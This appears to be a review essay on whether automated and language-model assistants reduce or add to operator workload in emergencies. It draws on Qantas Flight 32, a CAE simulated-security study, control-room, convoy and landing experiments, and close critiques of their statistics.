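An employer who assigns four drones to each operator based on quiet days has assigned at least twice as many as the operator can handle in a crisis. Even the corrected formula may overestimate how many drones an operator can handle, because it uses averages. Machines affected by the same problem, such as a storm or a lost radio link, tend to need help at the same time. If six drones need help at once and each takes 2 minutes, the last one waits 10 minutes.

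The same reasoning should apply to AI agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. An agent that can work unaided for an hour instead of 10 minutes has six times the neglect time. But if it also produces six times as much to check, so that each review takes 12 minutes instead of 2, fan-out stays at six. A longer neglect time lets a person supervise more agents only if review takes up a smaller share of the cycle. In an emergency, the agents' shared assumptions may all become outdated at once, and the supervisor then has to instruct each agent again.

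### Qantas Flight 32

On November 4, 2010, an Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 440 passengers, 24 cabin crew and five pilots. About four minutes later, as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet, the pilots heard two bangs. A turbine disc in one of the four engines had burst, and its fragments had cut through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires. These details come from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013).

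The A380's monitoring system, ECAM, detects faults and displays the procedure for each one, with the most important first. A pilot reads every step aloud, carries it out and marks it as done, and both pilots have to identify some of the switches before either touches them. ECAM does much of what an AI assistant would do in a cockpit, although it is not AI.

The first message, about an overheating turbine, appeared at 02:01:08 Universal Time. The procedure was to reduce thrust on the engine and watch it for 30 seconds. During that time a fire warning appeared for a second or two, and the 30 seconds began again. Many other messages followed, and *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response*, in the trade magazine Australian Aviation, cites reports of more than 50 warnings.

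The pilots told air traffic control that they would need about 30 minutes to deal with the messages. According to the ATSB's reconstruction, they reached the end of the list at 02:37:31, a little over 36 minutes after the first message. If there were 50 messages, they averaged one every 44 seconds. They then spent seven minutes reviewing the state of the aircraft. Elsewhere, the report gives a total of about 50 minutes for all the initial procedures.

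Some messages took much longer to handle than others. The fuel system was so badly damaged that the pilots worked hard to understand each fuel procedure before following it, and at one point the fuel display stayed up for eight minutes. Fuel procedures they had already completed came back after they reset the system that measures fuel. A low-oil notice for the ruined engine kept reappearing, although they had shut that engine down.

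The pilots also had to decide whether to trust the system. About nine minutes after the first message, they saw a warning about the yellow hydraulic system. The two engines that powered it were on the undamaged side, so the pilots suspected that ECAM itself was faulty. They compared the warning with the engine and hydraulic displays, discussed what they saw, and concluded that an ECAM malfunction was unlikely. They then decided to work through the messages as they appeared. Checking the source once took less work than checking every message separately. They still used their own judgement when the fuel procedures came up, and decided against transferring any more fuel because they did not know whether the tanks and pipes were intact.

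Meanwhile, cabin crew who could see the damaged wing tried to call the captain but got no response. The airline sent a message that it had received multiple failure reports from the aircraft, and the pilots had time only to acknowledge it. One of the pilots eventually went into the cabin to look at the damage. A passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed out that the tail camera view on the entertainment screens showed fuel streaming from the wing.

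The pilots coped partly by giving themselves time. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they asked to circle within 30 nautical miles of the airport and repeatedly reviewed that decision. They also divided the work, with the captain flying, mostly on autopilot, while the first officer handled the messages. The flight happened to carry three extra pilots, two of them for a training check, who inspected the wing, spoke to the passengers and helped work out whether the aircraft could stop on the runway.

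That calculation shows what it can take to recover from a poor answer. The extra pilots entered nine failed systems and the maximum landing weight into a laptop program, which applied a safety margin for each failure and returned no result. They had to realize that the program might return nothing even if the runway was long enough. They tried again with the true weight, which was 41 tonnes above the maximum. Above that limit the program applied the margin only once, so it now calculated that they could land with 100 metres to spare. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, one hour and 46 minutes after the first message.

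The messages added work, but they also helped the pilots. Airbus told the ATSB that every one corresponded to a real condition of the aircraft. The pilots could not see cut wires or failed valves, and without ECAM they would have had to infer the damage from their instruments and the way the aircraft handled. The operators at Three Mile Island had to make similar inferences amid a flood of unsorted alarms. On the A380, ECAM put urgent procedures first and held back some messages during the busiest phases of flight. The autopilot also kept working, which spared the captain most of the manual flying while the first officer read the messages.

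The most useful alerts may have been among the shortest. As the aircraft came in to land, a low-energy warning, meaning that it was flying too slowly for safety, sounded at 1,000 feet and again at 362 feet. The captain heard the warnings while watching the approach and increased thrust both times without having to consult a list. Airbus later confirmed that both warnings were genuine.

The messages were accurate and well ordered but still slow to handle, and the crew had time for them mainly because the aircraft could stay in the air. The ATSB thought the usual two pilots would probably have responded in a similar way, though they might have taken longer to land or dropped tasks that were not essential to safety. The investigators also found signs of a brief fire inside a fuel tank in the left wing, which went out because conditions in the tank could not sustain it. If the fire had kept burning,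 the pilots might have had to land with most of the messages unread.

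## A language-model assistant in a simulated security emergency

The messages on Qantas Flight 32 were ones that engineers had written in advance. A large language model (LLM), an AI that generates text, composes each message as it is needed, so it can address a situation nobody foresaw. But its users cannot learn the messages beforehand, and some may be wrong. Price and colleagues, four at the simulation company CAE and one at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, tested an LLM assistant on people guarding a simulated site.

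### Five units and up to fourteen threats

Participants watched a map of a secure site beside a waterway and directed a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle. Intruders, attacks, false alarms and environmental hazards appeared on the map at set times and stayed until someone dealt with them. To identify a threat, participants sent a unit close to it and read the unit's report in a separate window. A participant might learn from the drone that a suspicious figure was a lost civilian, for example, and then send the guard to help. Some threats needed more than one unit.

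Ten people each completed four sessions. Two sessions had low demand, with five threats appearing one after another over ten minutes. The other two had high demand, with 14 threats that could overlap and appeared every 43 seconds on average. Participants had the assistant in one session of each kind. In the sessions without it, its window stayed on the screen but did not update, so the layout was always the same.

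The assistant consisted of three OpenAI models. At the start, o1 took about two minutes to write a plan for the whole scenario, using the mission's goals, US Army manuals and the units' abilities. Participants never saw this plan. Whenever the event log changed, o1-mini used the plan to suggest a next step, such as sending the guard to the lost civilian. The suggestion usually appeared within about ten seconds. GPT-4o answered questions that participants typed. All the advice appeared as text in a command-line window, and participants could ignore it.

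The table gives the average results.

| Measure | 5 threats, no assistant | 5 threats, assistant | 14 threats, no assistant | 14 threats, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds looking at the map | 362.5 | 269.1 | 386.3 | 312.3 |
| Seconds looking at event reports | 112.7 | 73.6 | 92.3 | 64.7 |
| Seconds looking at the assistant | – | 108.9 | – | 91.8 |
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
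| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Seconds until investigation | 40.7 | 47.5 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| Seconds from investigation to resolution | 69.1 | 89.6 | 64.1 | 50.6 |
| Overall workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |
| Time pressure (NASA-TLX) | 30.5 | 53.0 | 73.5 | 77.5 |

### Where the participants looked

Participants spent about a fifth of their viewing time on the assistant, although they rarely asked it anything. In an average session they gave it four yes-or-no replies and asked it roughly one real question. Most of the time therefore went to monitoring and reading, and in the busy sessions it came to about nine seconds per minute.

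Nearly all of that time came from the other two windows. In the busy sessions, participants spent 74 seconds (19%) less on the map and 28 seconds (30%) less on the event reports. Participants who investigate fewer threats have fewer reports to read, which could explain some of the drop in time spent on reports. But in the quiet sessions they investigated almost as many threats with the assistant as without it, and still spent 35% less time on the reports. They may have relied on the assistant's account of an event instead of reading the report itself.

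Participants looked at the assistant for slightly less time when demand was high, and the difference could be due to chance, so they did not fixate on it under pressure. Spending a fifth of their viewing time on the assistant is not in itself attentional tunneling, because reading the advice would have been worthwhile if it had helped enough.

### More threats left alone

Under high demand, participants investigated an average of 11.7 of the 14 threats on their own and 9.4 with the assistant. The number of threats they never sent a unit to look at doubled, from 2.3 to 4.6 per session. The difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.006). With only five threats, participants investigated all five on their own and 4.8 with the assistant, which was not a significant drop.

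Participants resolved about as many threats with the assistant (5.8) as without it (5.9). One explanation is that resolving a threat required a free unit as well as attention. Participants had only one guard and could not send him to a second trespasser without abandoning the first. Noticing more threats would then not have led to resolving more. If so, the assistant did harm that does not show up in the count of resolved threats. On a real site, a threat that nobody has looked at might be a lost walker or an armed attacker.

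The average response times are less reassuring than they look because they leave out threats that participants never investigated. Participants could average 73 seconds to reach a threat in both conditions and still miss twice as many with the assistant.

In their abstract, Price and colleagues report no measurable improvement in threat outcomes or response times, and in their conclusion they call performance comparable across conditions. Both statements understate the drop in investigations, which is the best-supported performance result in the study. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe this drop as a meaningful effect of distraction.

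### Felt workload and trust

The abstract also states that the assistant's demands on attention worsened workload, usability and trust, "especially when task demand was high". But average overall workload rose more under low demand, by 12.3 points compared with 4.8 under high demand. Time pressure rose by 22.5 points under low demand and 4 under high demand. A participant with only five threats to handle has spare time, which a window that keeps producing text can fill. Under high demand, participants already rated time pressure at 73.5 out of 100, so their ratings had less room to rise.

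The rise in overall workload with the assistant was not significant across the two levels of demand (p = 0.087), and its size did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.445). The assistant's effect on time pressure was significant with the two levels combined (p = 0.019), but not at either level alone. The study therefore gives some evidence that the assistant made people feel more rushed, and weaker evidence that it increased their overall workload.

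Clumsy automation should add the most work at the busiest times. The workload ratings do not show this pattern, and on their own they would suggest that the assistant was mainly a nuisance when demand was low. The investigations do show it, falling by 4 percentage points under low demand and by 16.5 under high demand.

Trust in the assistant fell from 70.0 under low demand to 52.5 under high demand, and ratings of its reliability and competence fell from 79.5 to 62.0. The assistant may have given worse advice when threats overlapped, or participants may have had less time to judge whether its advice made sense. The drop in trust (p = 0.029) is less certain than it appears, because Price and colleagues did not correct for the four comparisons they made on this questionnaire. The correction they used elsewhere would raise the p value to about 0.12, but the drop in perceived reliability would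 remain statistically significant.

The usability ratings give little support to the abstract either. They were 3 points lower with the assistant under low demand and 5.5 points lower under high demand, but the overall effect was not significant (p = 0.302).

### Weaknesses of the experiment

All ten participants worked for CAE's British defence and security business, and none reported any military experience. Employees might favour their company's product, which makes the unfavourable results somewhat more believable. The lack of experience is a bigger problem, because participants had to learn both the simulation and the assistant in a single visit of at most 90 minutes. Price and colleagues acknowledge that this extra learning could have masked any benefits of the assistant. An experienced guard commander might need only a glance at each suggestion, or might stop looking at the window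 altogether.

A sample of ten can reliably detect only large effects. A comparison of this kind has an 80% chance of finding a difference only if the difference is about as large as the standard deviation of people's individual changes, and correcting for multiple comparisons would raise that threshold. The failure to detect an effect on resolved threats is therefore weak evidence that there was none. If a participant's scores with and without the assistant were unrelated, the margin of error would be about two threats in either direction. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, so the true drop in investigations may be smaller than 2.3 threats.

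The statistics also contain errors. Price and colleagues used analyses of variance with 36 error degrees of freedom, which would be right if 40 people had each completed one session. Ten people each completed four sessions, so the figure should be nine. The correct analysis compares each person's sessions with one another, and it could make the p value for overall workload smaller or larger than 0.087.

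Some of the printed test statistics also do not match their p values. For the assistant's effect on time pressure, the paper gives F = 0.39 and p = 0.019, but an F that small corresponds to a p value of about 0.54. (F compares the variation an effect explains with the variation left over.) The published averages and standard deviations yield an F of about 6.0, which fits the p value, so the printed F seems to be wrong. Beside the effects on viewing time, the paper prints the F values for whether the assistant's effect depended on demand instead.

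These errors do not affect the two most important results, viewing time and threats investigated. For both, Price and colleagues also compared each person's sessions directly, using the correct nine degrees of freedom, and found clear differences under high demand.

### Whether distraction was the cause

Price and colleagues infer that participants investigated fewer threats because the assistant distracted them from the map. This is the most natural reading, since the time spent viewing the map and the number of investigations fell together. But the assistant also gave advice, which could have changed what participants did.

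Some participants may have waited for a suggestion before acting, and others may have followed bad ones. The assistant had no information on where any of the units were, so it could rank threats only by their descriptions. It also made things up, telling one participant that the main entrance was on the north side of the site, where the map showed water, and another that more armed units were available when there was only one. The researchers read the logs and judged most of the advice credible, but did not score its accuracy or report how often participants followed it.

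The assistant could also reveal what a threat was before any unit had reached it, because o1 had read the scenario's files. Participants who learned this way that an alarm was false had less reason to send anyone to check. Price and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so leaving some threats uninvestigated may have been sensible.

The task may also have been too easy to need advice. The right response to almost every threat was to send a suitable unit and leave it there. If a participant already knows what to do, even perfect advice saves almost nothing and still takes time to read. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how much an unnecessary assistant burdens its user, but a poor test of whether a useful assistant's help outweighs that burden.

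Researchers could separate these explanations by adding two conditions, one in which the window shows correct advice that an expert wrote in advance and one in which it shows irrelevant text of the same length. If participants missed as many threats with the expert's advice as with the model's, reading would be the cause. If they missed fewer, the quality of the advice would matter more.

### A rescue game with help on request

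There seems to be no direct replication yet. The closest study from 2026, Oveisi and Manjunatha's *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, also combined a language model with eye tracking. Thirteen people recruited at Oklahoma State University moved through a grid of rooms, avoiding fire and looking for victims whose health declined with every step. They played for up to 15 minutes at a time, twice with a language model and once without. The model gave advice only when a player pressed a key, in either a single sentence or a briefing of three or four.

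Players again looked less at the task and more at the text when they had the model. They rescued more victims per move and scored about 267 more points, but they did not save significantly more victims in total. Their pupils also varied more in size, which Oveisi and Manjunatha interpret as a sign of greater mental load or arousal.

The model's advice may explain little of the increase in scores. Each request also displayed the victims' health for five seconds, which players without the model never saw. A player gained 10 points for a living victim but lost 20 for picking up a dead one and 10 for a decoy. The number of people saved hardly changed, so most of the extra points probably came from avoiding these penalties. A health display without any advice would have helped players avoid them.

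Oveisi and Manjunatha also divided players into "experts" and "novices" by their results in two tests of visual attention. The experts looked at the game more when they had the model, and the researchers think these players were checking its advice against what they saw. This is plausible, but nobody in the study was a trained rescuer, and dividing 13 people into two groups leaves very few in each.

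The study supports the finding that text draws the eyes away from the task, but not that this makes performance worse. The help may have done less harm because players could choose when to ask for it. At CAE, suggestions arrived whenever the log changed, even when the participant was busy with something else.

Other studies from 2026 provide less evidence about emergencies. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) reports a pilot with four military image analysts, but the pilot measured their workload only when they worked without AI. Language models can lower workload when they replace something harder to use. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) found this when they compared a chat assistant with a dashboard in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, although the advantage shrank as the tasks became more complex.

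### What a stronger model would change

The three models that Price and colleagues used date from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month. In the same experiment, current models would probably give better advice and invent fewer entrances and armed units. They might also reveal less about future events. Price and colleagues had instructed the assistant not to reveal them, and noticed that newer models followed this instruction better.

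Better advice would still need checking. *AeroCopilotBench* (August 2026), a test of language-model agents on aircraft emergency procedures, found that the agents sometimes left out steps and sometimes relied on general knowledge where a particular aircraft required something different. A stronger model also could not make up for missing data. Without the units' positions, no model can work out which one would reach an intruder first.

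A faster model would help when events move quickly. When a new threat appears every 43 seconds, a suggestion that takes ten seconds to generate may arrive after the participant has acted. Speed is also one of the main reasons armed forces are interested in these models. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental system intended to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. The minutes an officer spends reading a plan matter little if it would otherwise have taken days to make, but in an emergency, reading a suggestion can take longer than generating it.

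Participants spent 92 seconds looking at the assistant in a busy session, which at 200 words a minute would be enough to read about 300 words, or 22 per threat. That leaves room only for terse answers, but *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) describes a strong tendency in current models to give long, comprehensive answers even when users ask for something narrow. It attributes this partly to training that associates length with helpfulness. Operators cannot simply read faster, either. In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that readers under time pressure skipped more words, looked back less often, and understood and remembered less of the text.

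Text on a screen can nevertheless help in an emergency. In *Impact of Decision-Support Tools on Novice Workload in VR*, Yu, Rowan and colleagues (2025) had 33 people with little experience of firefighting at sea lead a team against a ship fire in virtual reality. An automated tool, which the researchers do not describe as a language model, guided them through the procedures. They scored an average of 73.75 without guidance, 80.74 with written guidance in their field of view, 86.64 with spoken guidance and 82.31 with both. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly across these conditions.

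Some of these participants called the text distracting, and one did not remember seeing it, yet as a group they did better with it than with no aid. They were following a procedure they did not know well, so each instruction was worth reading. Most of CAE's participants probably knew what to do once they had identified a threat. A stronger model would be more useful to them only if the task required something they did not already know.

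## Assistance that lowered workload, and what it cost

Good advice can save more work in a chemical plant than it could at CAE's simulated site, because an operator who sees the pressure in a tank falling may not know why, or how far to open a valve. Experiments in simulated control rooms and vehicles provide the strongest evidence against the fourth premise, that at peak demand an assistant adds more work than it saves. They also suggest what operators may lose when an assistant reduces their workload.

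### Faster responses in a simulated plant

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues tested an AI decision support system on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The system is built around a dynamic influence diagram, a model that uses probabilities to link readings, faults, actions and their costs. When a reading conflicts with the plant's settings, the model identifies a fault that would explain it. The model then predicts the plant's state for each of the next ten minutes and recommends the actions with the lowest expected cost, counting a tank explosion, for example, as a loss of about $1 million.

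In the simplest of three scenarios, the automatic control of a nitrogen valve fails and pressure drops in the methanol tank, which could make the tank implode. The model recommends switching the valve to manual and setting the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, which learned by trial and error, narrows this to 5.6. If its figure falls outside the model's range, the system discards it. The system shows the operator the likely fault, its possible consequences and a short list of actions.

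In the second scenario, the nitrogen supply itself fails. Switching to a backup takes two minutes, and during that time the operator has to slow a pump to limit the loss of pressure. In the third, part of the cooling system fails, and the operator has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor at a safe temperature until someone in the field makes the repair.

The 48 volunteers were mostly students, many of them taking a master's degree in chemical engineering. The decision support system was given to 25 of them, and both groups had the plant's ordinary procedures on a screen. People with the system reacted faster and took the right action sooner in the first two scenarios. In the third scenario, which was the most complex, the groups did not differ significantly. These results count against the fourth premise, because an assistant that took more time than it saved would have slowed its users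 down.

The evidence on workload is weaker. Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the system reduced it, but overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly. Of the six ratings, only frustration was significantly lower with the system. If the ratings were independent, six tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about a quarter of the time. Heart rates were also lower, but only 31 people provided usable data, and the difference was borderline in one test (p = 0.05) and not significant in another (p = 0.09).

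An earlier experiment found a clearer reduction in workload. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2012 study by Hsieh and colleagues in which 32 graduate students had to choose the right procedure for faults in a nuclear plant. A support system cut their errors and decision time by 25% each, and they reported less mental workload. The system used fixed rules to filter out irrelevant alarms, so they had less to read.

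### What the users knew about the plant

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured situation awareness in two ways. After each scenario, participants rated their own understanding in a questionnaire, and the groups' ratings did not differ significantly. During each scenario, an experimenter also asked participants what was happening, what they planned to do and what result they expected. People with the decision support system scored lower on these questions overall.

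Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who worked through the ordinary procedures took longer but learned more about the plant. They recommend the system mainly for when an operator cannot follow the full procedure. The loss of awareness is not certain, though. Abbas and colleagues, who analysed 47 participants, report increased situation awareness in their abstract but warn of a possible reduction in the introduction to the same article.

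The comparison is part of a larger experiment in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024). The experiment divided 92 people into four groups. Two groups had paper procedures, one had on-screen procedures, and one had on-screen procedures and the AI system. The group with paper procedures and alarms colour-coded by priority rated its procedures most helpful, by a small margin.

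People also used the AI system in very different ways. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that many people who had the system preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures. Several did not notice a suggestion at first. Some tried to follow both the AI's suggestion and the procedure, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. Others turned to it only when they realized they had no time for the full procedure.

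The group averages therefore include people who hardly used the assistant. It may have helped those who relied on it more than the averages show, though the people who gave up on it may have been those it would have burdened most. People also chose to use the assistant when time ran short, whereas Sinaiko's early finding was that people overrode a computer more often under heavy load.

### Smaller pupils

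Pupils widen with mental effort, so measuring them can help check what people say about their workload. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) analysed physiological data from 41 participants in the same experiment, 21 with the decision support system and 20 without. They measured pupil size during the first critical alarm and adjusted for pupil size before it.

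| Scenario | Pupil diameter without support | Pupil diameter with support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (simplest) | 3.63 mm | 3.30 mm |
| 2 | 3.50 mm | 3.31 mm |
| 3 (most complex) | 3.62 mm | 3.31 mm |

Pupils were smaller with the system (p = 0.0029), and the difference did not vary significantly between scenarios. If the assistant had added the most work when the task was hardest, the gap should have shrunk or reversed in the third scenario. Skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the groups. Neither did pulse, although it was seven to nine beats a minute lower with the system (p = 0.148).

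The result for pupils is also less certain than its p value suggests. The degrees of freedom imply that the researchers treated about 91 measurements as if each came from a different person, but they had at most 41 people, most of whom provided several. If three measurements from one person gave no more information than one, the p value could be as high as about 0.09. The data also come from the 2024 experiment, so the analysis reexamines the same people rather than replicating the result.

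### Relief for drivers, none for lookouts

An assistant can lower one crew member's workload without lowering another's. Stevenson (2025), in *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives*, divided 240 people from the Tuscaloosa, Alabama, area into 40 teams of six. Only three had served in the military. Each team travelled in a convoy of three simulated vehicles, each with a driver and a lookout, and searched for targets such as particular vehicles or pedestrians. The lookouts also watched a series of shapes on a tablet and tapped when one matched a written description.

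Every team made four 16-minute drives in random order. On one they had no help, and on another the vehicles drove themselves. On a third, an object-detection system outlined targets on a tablet and played a sound, but only for the lookout in the lead car. On the fourth they had both kinds of help. The table shows average workload out of 100, calculated from Stevenson's published averages for the six ratings in a modified NASA-TLX.

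| Help | Drivers' workload | Lookouts' workload |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 48 |
| Object detection | 40 | 49 |
| Self-driving vehicles | 31 | 48 |
| Both | 33 | 49 |

Self-driving vehicles cut the drivers' workload by about a quarter. More than half of the drop came from lower physical demand and less need for drivers to monitor their own performance. Mental demand fell only from 52 to 46, perhaps because the drivers still had to search for targets and be ready to take the wheel.

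The lookouts' workload hardly changed under any condition. Two of the three had no object detection, so a modest benefit to the third might not show in the average. But the third lookout still had to match shapes, and also had to tap each target on the tablet to confirm it. The system pointed out things to look at but took over none of the lookout's tasks, whereas the drivers no longer had to steer. This fits the earlier suggestion that automation relieves people more reliably when it takes over a task than when it advises them on one.

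Stevenson analysed only workload ratings, so the results do not show whether drivers whose workload fell found more targets. The results show that assistance can lower workload, but the route was straight and the drives were not emergencies, so the study did not directly test peak demand.

### Faster missions for the same effort

A team in a crisis might accept a higher workload for a better result, so Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, combined workload and performance in a single score. They studied 28 US soldiers in two teams of 14, who each completed ten simulated combat missions over five days. Each team had two squads, each controlling one crewed vehicle and two robotic ones.

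In half the missions, a decision support system alerted soldiers when it might help to change tasks or formation. A driver who was not needed for a while could, for example, start watching the surroundings for another vehicle. Mullins and Fiore scored each soldier as follows:

efficiency = standardized performance − standardized workload

A standardized score is the number of standard deviations a value is above or below the average. Performance was how quickly the team finished the mission, and workload was the NASA-TLX score without the question about performance. With the system, average efficiency rose from −0.27 to −0.07 in one team and from −0.70 to 0 in the other.

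A rise of 0.7 could come from missions becoming 0.7 standard deviations faster at the same workload, from workload falling by 0.7 at the same speed, or from speed improving by a full standard deviation while workload rose by 0.3. Mullins and Fiore do not report workload separately, but they describe performance gains that outweighed increases in workload. If so, the system improved performance even though it made the soldiers work harder. That challenges the argument's conclusion about performance but does not show that assistants reduce work.

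Commanders benefited much less than drivers and gunners. Mullins and Fiore think this was because commanders still had to judge the system's suggestions before passing them on to the team. The rest of the crew may therefore have benefited partly because the commander checked the suggestions for them.

The evidence is also weaker than 28 soldiers and ten missions make it seem, because every soldier on a team had the same mission time. The performance comparison therefore rests on only 20 missions, ten with the system and ten without. The team whose members knew each other less well gained more, but two teams are too few to show that familiarity was the reason.

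### When low workload is a warning sign

Workload can fall because an assistant does part of the job well or because the operator has stopped checking its work. Skipping the checks saves time at first, and a questionnaire given before any mistakes came to light would record only an improvement.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Suppose a check takes 5 seconds and an error that gets through takes an hour to repair. If the system makes one error in 1,000 messages, each check prevents an average of 3.6 seconds of repairs, so skipping it is reasonable. If the system makes one error in 100 messages, each check prevents an average of 36 seconds of repairs, and skipping it is complacent. An operator who has seen 50 correct messages cannot tell which of these systems they have.

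Missing an error does not prove that an operator was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki pointed out in 2000 that someone who checks at the right rate will still miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to compare how often people check with how often they should.

Complacency seems to depend on having other work to do. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to track a target and manage fuel on a screen while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught about a third of its failures. When it alternated between high and low, they caught about four-fifths. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. A crisis adds other tasks, so people could check the assistant less just when an unusual situation makes it more likely to be wrong.

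An operator is out of the loop when they have lost track of what an automated system is doing and are therefore slow to notice a fault or take over. This can happen even to someone who reads every message, because they can't learn from a list of conclusions how the plant reached its present state. Bainbridge's operators were trying to avoid this problem when they came in early to get a feel for the process. In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions with help from an expert system that then broke down. Those who had been less aware of the situation were slower to decide on their own.

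Low workload combined with low situation awareness is more worrying than either alone. The control-room experiment may have produced both, but the system kept working, so the operators never had to work without it.

### The truck on the runway

One argument for automation is that people with less to do can notice unexpected events. Heavy workloads seem to make people miss them. Kennedy (2021), in *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task*, cites an experiment by Cartwright-Finch and Lavie in which 18 of 20 people missed an unexpected object under high load, compared with 9 of 20 under low load.

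Kennedy tested the argument with data from 60 people at NASA's Langley Research Center, none of them commercial pilots. After three practice flights, each person completed the last five minutes of a simulated landing. A third of them only monitored the automation, a third steered while it controlled the speed, and a third controlled both. About ten seconds before touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway. The simulation stopped before a collision, and participants answered questions about what they had seen.

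| Condition | Average workload (NASA-TLX) | Missed the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 25.3 | 12 of 20 |
| Partial automation | 35.0 | 4 of 20 |
| Manual control | 40.1 | 8 of 20 |

The people with full automation had the lowest workload and missed the truck most often. They missed it significantly more often than people with partial automation, but the difference between full automation and manual control could be due to chance. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 30 percentage points either way. The data do not support the idea that people automatically turn spare attention to the outside world.

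People with partial automation may have done best because steering kept them looking at the runway while the automatic speed control freed some of their attention. Trained pilots might do better in every condition, since they know that vehicles sometimes stray onto runways.

Kennedy also found that people with smaller pupils were more likely to miss the truck. Each millimetre smaller multiplied the odds by about four. The smaller pupils in the control room are therefore harder to interpret, because they could mean that the assistant made the job easier or that its users were less engaged in the job. The users responded faster, which suggests the job was easier, but they gave weaker answers about the plant, which suggests they were less engaged.

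However, Kennedy measured pupils during the eight seconds after the truck began to move. Seeing a truck on the runway could itself widen the pupils, so the measurement may partly reflect detection instead of predicting it. Testing prediction would require measuring pupils before the truck appears.

### More automation, better routines and worse failures

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments to study what happens as automation does more of a job. They used a common model that divides a job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. If a valve sticks, for example, software could highlight an odd reading, identify the valve as the cause, recommend shutting off the pipe, or shut it off itself. The degree of automation is higher when the software handles later stages or leaves people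 less to do within a stage.

As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved. Workload also fell while the automation worked, though this trend was weaker. But people's situation awareness declined, and they performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the bigger the tree, the harder it falls.

The drawbacks seemed most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. One plausible reason is that operators can follow a recommendation without thinking about the state of the plant, whereas with only a diagnosis they have to think about it to work out what to do. The formaldehyde plant's decision support system makes such recommendations, telling its users which valve to adjust and to what value.

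Other evidence favours partial automation over full automation. Kennedy's participants noticed the truck most often with partial automation. Amazu and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Endsley and Kaber for the view that intermediate levels help keep operators in the loop.

Automation can improve results overall even if operators do worse when it fails than they would without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator resolves 80% of emergencies alone, 95% with an assistant that works and 50% with one that fails. If the assistant fails in a share p of emergencies, the operator resolves 95% − 45% × p of them. This is more than the 80% resolved alone when p is less than one third.

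This calculation should use the assistant's reliability in emergencies rather than its overall reliability. If one hour in 1,000 is an emergency, an assistant could be right 99.9% of the time and wrong in every emergency. Failures may also be more common in emergencies, because designers and training data cover unusual events less well than ordinary ones.

It is uncertain how far the lumberjack effect applies to professionals. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested licensed operators in a nuclear control-room simulator and reported in 2019 that the expected trade-offs did not appear. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. Experienced crews may keep track of a plant whatever the automation does, but one disputed experiment does not establish this.

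### Assistants that kept working

The four sets of experiments differ in ways that affect what they imply about a crisis.

| Experiment | Form of help | Users | Practice beforehand | Failures of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control room (Mietkiewicz and colleagues) | Short list of actions with exact settings | Mostly students | About an hour | First advice sometimes wrong, then corrected |
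| Convoy (Stevenson) | Self-driving, or outlined targets with a sound | Local adults | A seven-minute drive | None described |
| Combat (Mullins and Fiore) | Cues to change tasks or formation | Soldiers | Not described | None described |
| Landing (Kennedy) | Automatic steering and speed control | Non-pilots | Three flights | None described |

The control-room experiment comes closest to an emergency, and its assistant had advantages that the language model in CAE's experiment lacked. It received live readings from the plant, its model included the physical equations for the tank, and its designers built it around the three test scenarios. It also gave a few specific instructions instead of a stream of text. Lack of practice is less likely to explain the different results, because neither group had more than about an hour to learn the task.

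The control-room system gave some unsuccessful advice. In the second scenario, it first attributed the problem to the automatic control, then identified the failed nitrogen supply when it reassessed the plant ten seconds later. In the third, the first adjustment it recommended did not solve the problem, and it then told the user to call the supervisor. The system corrected itself in both cases, so users did not have to detect the mistake. Users were significantly faster with the system in the second scenario but not in the third.

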